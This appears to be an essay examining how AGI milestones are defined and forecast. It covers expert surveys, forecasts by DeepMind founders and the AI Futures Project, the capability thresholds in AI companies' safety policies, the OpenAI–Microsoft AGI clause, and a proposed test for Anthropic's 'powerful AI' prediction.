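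The survey's median date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, also fits this reading. It was 27 years away, or 2050, which is three years after the forecast date for machines doing every task, even though solving such a problem is one of those tasks. The gap is small and different respondents answered the two questions, but it suggests that 2047 was too early by the respondents' own estimates, as well as 2116 perhaps being too late.

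A forecast can depend heavily on whether it includes the last few tasks. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could already automate 21.5% of them, and gave even odds that it could automate 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. On this forecast, going from 90% to 99% would take 25 years, as long as going from 21.5% to 90%.

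The forecast date depended even on the kind of answer requested. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance of reaching it by particular years. For every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

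Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, three years after the survey rather than the forecast 27, although a strict judge might object that Alpöge guided the work. Respondents most often named computing and mathematics occupations as among the last to be automated. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, which it asks about quantities such as AI's electricity use. These questions are easier to settle because they require no comparison with human performance.

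### What current forecasters are forecasting

DeepMind co-founders Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis seem to expect AGI at nearly the same time. On 25 November 2026, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI, which can do what people typically can, at 65% before 2028, according to Digg. In September he had been "comfortable" with 50% by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

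Hassabis sets a much higher standard. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his January definition, which covers all human cognitive capabilities, including Einstein's ability to devise a new theory of physics and Picasso's to create a new kind of art. Hassabis then added the physical skill of elite athletes. Legg's nearest equivalent is full AGI, which would follow three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

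In December 2025, Legg put full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would then come between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis's dates, late 2028 to late 2029, are at least a year earlier, although Legg's headline date is earlier than Hassabis's. Legg may have shortened the three-to-six-year gap since December 2025.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones mostly by what an AI company would choose. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an automated coder as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is one that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The third milestone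 is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the median date for the automated coder at mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much earlier. They all now think the superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The main reason was METR's finding that the speed of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November.

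In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander uses "AGI" to mean AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Reference | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | What people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Full AGI | The whole range of human thought | 3–6 years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis | AGI | All human cognitive abilities, including the greatest | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
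| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | The best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Top-expert-dominating AI | Top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Alexander | AGI | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 |

If one milestone includes everything that another requires, a consistent forecaster can't give the harder one a higher probability by the same date. An AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks could surely do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Yet the AI Futures Project gives the harder milestone at least 35% before 2028, while Alexander gives the easier one 25% by 2027. The difference in definitions should have made the AI Futures Project's number lower, so the gap must come from a disagreement about the future.

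The same applies to Legg and the AI Futures Project. They could agree about minimal AGI, but the gap Legg puts between minimal and full AGI leaves almost no chance of full AGI before 2028. Full AGI requires somewhat more than beating top experts, but probably not enough to explain the difference between their forecasts. The forecasters seem to disagree mainly about how quickly AI would improve once it could do AI research.

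Other disagreements are about timing, with both sides using the same definition. Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition and says that AGI won't arrive this decade. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* uses the AI Futures Project's definition of a superhuman AI researcher and puts the probability of one arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under".

The choice of definition still shifts AGI forecasts by several years. Legg puts three to six years between minimal and full AGI, and that gap comes entirely from changing the reference level. But Hassabis shortened his forecast from "5 to 10 years" in January to two or three in October, apparently without changing his definition, so new evidence can now move a date about as far as a new definition can. In the 2023 survey, the wording of the question had affected forecasts far more than a year of news did.

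Forecasts can also assume different conditions. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They admitted in August that they had not been clear about this, and that some of them had been making a different assumption from the one their published notes implied. A reader who compares their dates with a forecast that allows for a government pause may mistake a disagreement about politics for one about technology.

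### Turning a milestone into a number

A company can keep both its engineers and its AI, so nobody will observe it choosing between them. The AI Futures Project therefore has to link the automated coder to something measurable. It first used METR's time horizon, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* states that no one knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

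The preferred measure is now coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In the simplest version of the model, the uplift minus one doubles every d months. If the uplift is u today and U is the value for an automated coder, the wait in months is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which give about 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. The group's full model puts the automated coder at an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which adds less than four months. Uncertainty about today's uplift matters far more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from there the wait would be 44 months. Forecasters who want to agree on this milestone would do better to measure how much AI helps engineers now than to argue about the exact threshold.

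### A public question and its small print

Metaculus has long had a question on when the first "weakly general" AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. It avoids the word "human-level" by listing four tests that a single system must pass:

- a conversation test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person
- at least 90% on a set of questions about what pronouns refer to
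- a score at the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

Two of the listed conditions are now hard to apply as written. The Loebner Prize has not taken place since 2019, so somebody has to judge what would have won it. Companies also train language models on so much of the internet that they could almost never show that a model had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Models passed the required SAT score years ago, but the question was still open at the end of 2025, and forecasters disagreed about whether to apply such conditions literally.

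A literal reading could keep the question open long after AI had transformed mathematics, while a loose one could resolve it on a system that failed a stated condition. The literal reading is fairer to people who have already made forecasts, but it means they are partly predicting when someone will bother to build a system with an unusual training set and test it on an old video game. Naming a substitute test in advance, and a person to decide doubtful cases, could have avoided much of this problem.

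### Safety thresholds described as jobs

AI companies define levels in similar detail in their own safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High threshold for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches this threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a high-performing mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

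The fixed year matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, a series of modest improvements could automate most of its research without any single model crossing the threshold. But the 2024 baseline gets harder to use every year. OpenAI's researchers no longer work as they did then, and those who joined later never worked that way, so the company can only estimate how much they would achieve without today's AI.

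OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) covers two models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public after finding that it meets this threshold, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol does not meet it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the five tests OpenAI used to decide this: finding out why past experiments failed, writing faster programs for an OpenAI chip, speeding up the training of a small language model, improving a trained model on a fixed budget, and building models for machine-learning competitions.

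None of these tests measures what a researcher achieves with a mid-career engineer's help. OpenAI has to infer that from the scores and from its own experience with the model. Mowshowitz considers the tests good enough when combined with that experience, which outsiders lack. OpenAI also makes the decision itself, with advice from an internal safety group. It announced in September that it had an automated research "intern", and in November that a released model helped each researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would, although a person takes many years to get from one stage to the other.

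One threshold in Anthropic's policy in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. This is probably a higher standard than OpenAI's, even though "entry-level" sounds lower than "mid-career", because replacing a junior colleague means doing the whole job, including the parts that AI does badly. OpenAI's imaginary engineer only has to assist someone. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold well before Anthropic's.

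As its automated tests became too easy, Anthropic came to rely heavily on asking its own staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. The staff know the job well, but they also work for the company that would face extra duties if they said yes. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and replaced the junior researcher threshold with one for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. The new threshold is closer to the danger the policy is meant to address, but it is no easier to measure.

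A threshold can be defined without comparing the model to a human worker. For cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a high-level goal. Testers can check this by giving a model hardened software and seeing whether it breaks in, though they would still have to decide how many systems count as "many".

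Whether a model is judged to have reached a level depends on the burden of proof as well as the wording. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, which was enough to trigger its precautions. A forecasting question would normally need positive evidence to resolve "yes". The same uncertain test result can therefore justify both restricting a model and leaving a forecast unresolved. Both decisions can be correct, because missing a dangerous model does far more harm than resolving a forecast late.

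### The AGI clause

Aguilera Briones separates contractual triggers from definitions meant to describe or measure AGI, since a trigger grants or removes rights simply because the parties agreed to it. The best-known trigger was in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its largest early investor. Microsoft's licences covered only technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." (quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). OpenAI's board was to decide when AGI had arrived.

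This gave the decision to OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome because declaring AGI would let it keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft. The definition was loose enough that a declaration could be justified early or disputed for years. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed in 2023 on a financial test, under which AGI would require systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

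Accountants can measure profits more easily than "most economically valuable work", but the financial test had little to do with human ability. A mediocre assistant might pass it by having a billion subscribers, and a brilliant system might fail if competition had driven its price down to cost. The parties could also dispute whether a system was "capable of generating" the profits, since they would have had to agree on a forecast.

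In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI, but OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel verified AGI. The panel removed much of the conflict of interest, but the companies didn't say in the announcement what test it would apply, so the experts would have had to use the same vague definition.

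A further agreement in April 2026 removed the problem by having OpenAI's payments run until 2030, whatever progress its technology makes. When OpenAI's president spoke of "the AGI era" that September, the remark therefore had no effect on what the company owed Microsoft. A fixed date works better for two companies that mainly want to know who pays whom, though it doesn't measure AI capability.

### Rewriting a prediction

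A forecast needs to state a level of capability as well as a date when readers want to know the level. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls for more precision and says the prediction is unlikely to come true.

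The Nobel Prize winner is a poor reference, because there is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering. Here is a version that somebody could settle:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| System | Any one AI system, released or not, that exists by 31 March 2027 |
| Tasks | 100 new projects, 20 in each of Amodei's five fields, each likely to take an expert two weeks |
| Conditions | Same instructions, internet access and software as the person; at most two weeks; no human help |
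| Cost | No more than the person's fee |
| Population | Winners of a leading international prize in the field |
| Statistic | One winner, chosen at random, for each project |
| Reliability | Work at least as good as the winner's on 10 or more of the 20 projects, in at least four of the five fields |
| Judges | Three outside specialists per project, who don't know which work is the AI's |
| If nobody completes the test by the end of 2027 | The question is void |

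The passing score requires somewhat more than parity with the prize winners, and forecasters should allow for that. Suppose an AI is exactly as good as the prize winners, so that its work has a 50% chance of meeting the standard on each project. It would reach 10 out of 20 in a given field about 59% of the time, but it would do so in at least four fields only 32% of the time. An AI with a 60% chance on each project would reach that score in at least four fields 87% of the time.

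The test would also be expensive. One hundred 80-hour projects would take 8,000 hours of the winners' time, which at $300 an hour comes to $2.4 million before paying the judges. Prize winners may refuse to take part at any price, in which case the organisers would have to accept less distinguished experts and say so before the test began. Anthropic could fairly object that two-week projects leave out the speed and the huge number of copies that Amodei also had in mind, so the test would need a second question about both. A sceptic could object that Nobel Prizes reward discoveries that take years, which would call for longer projects and a later deadline.
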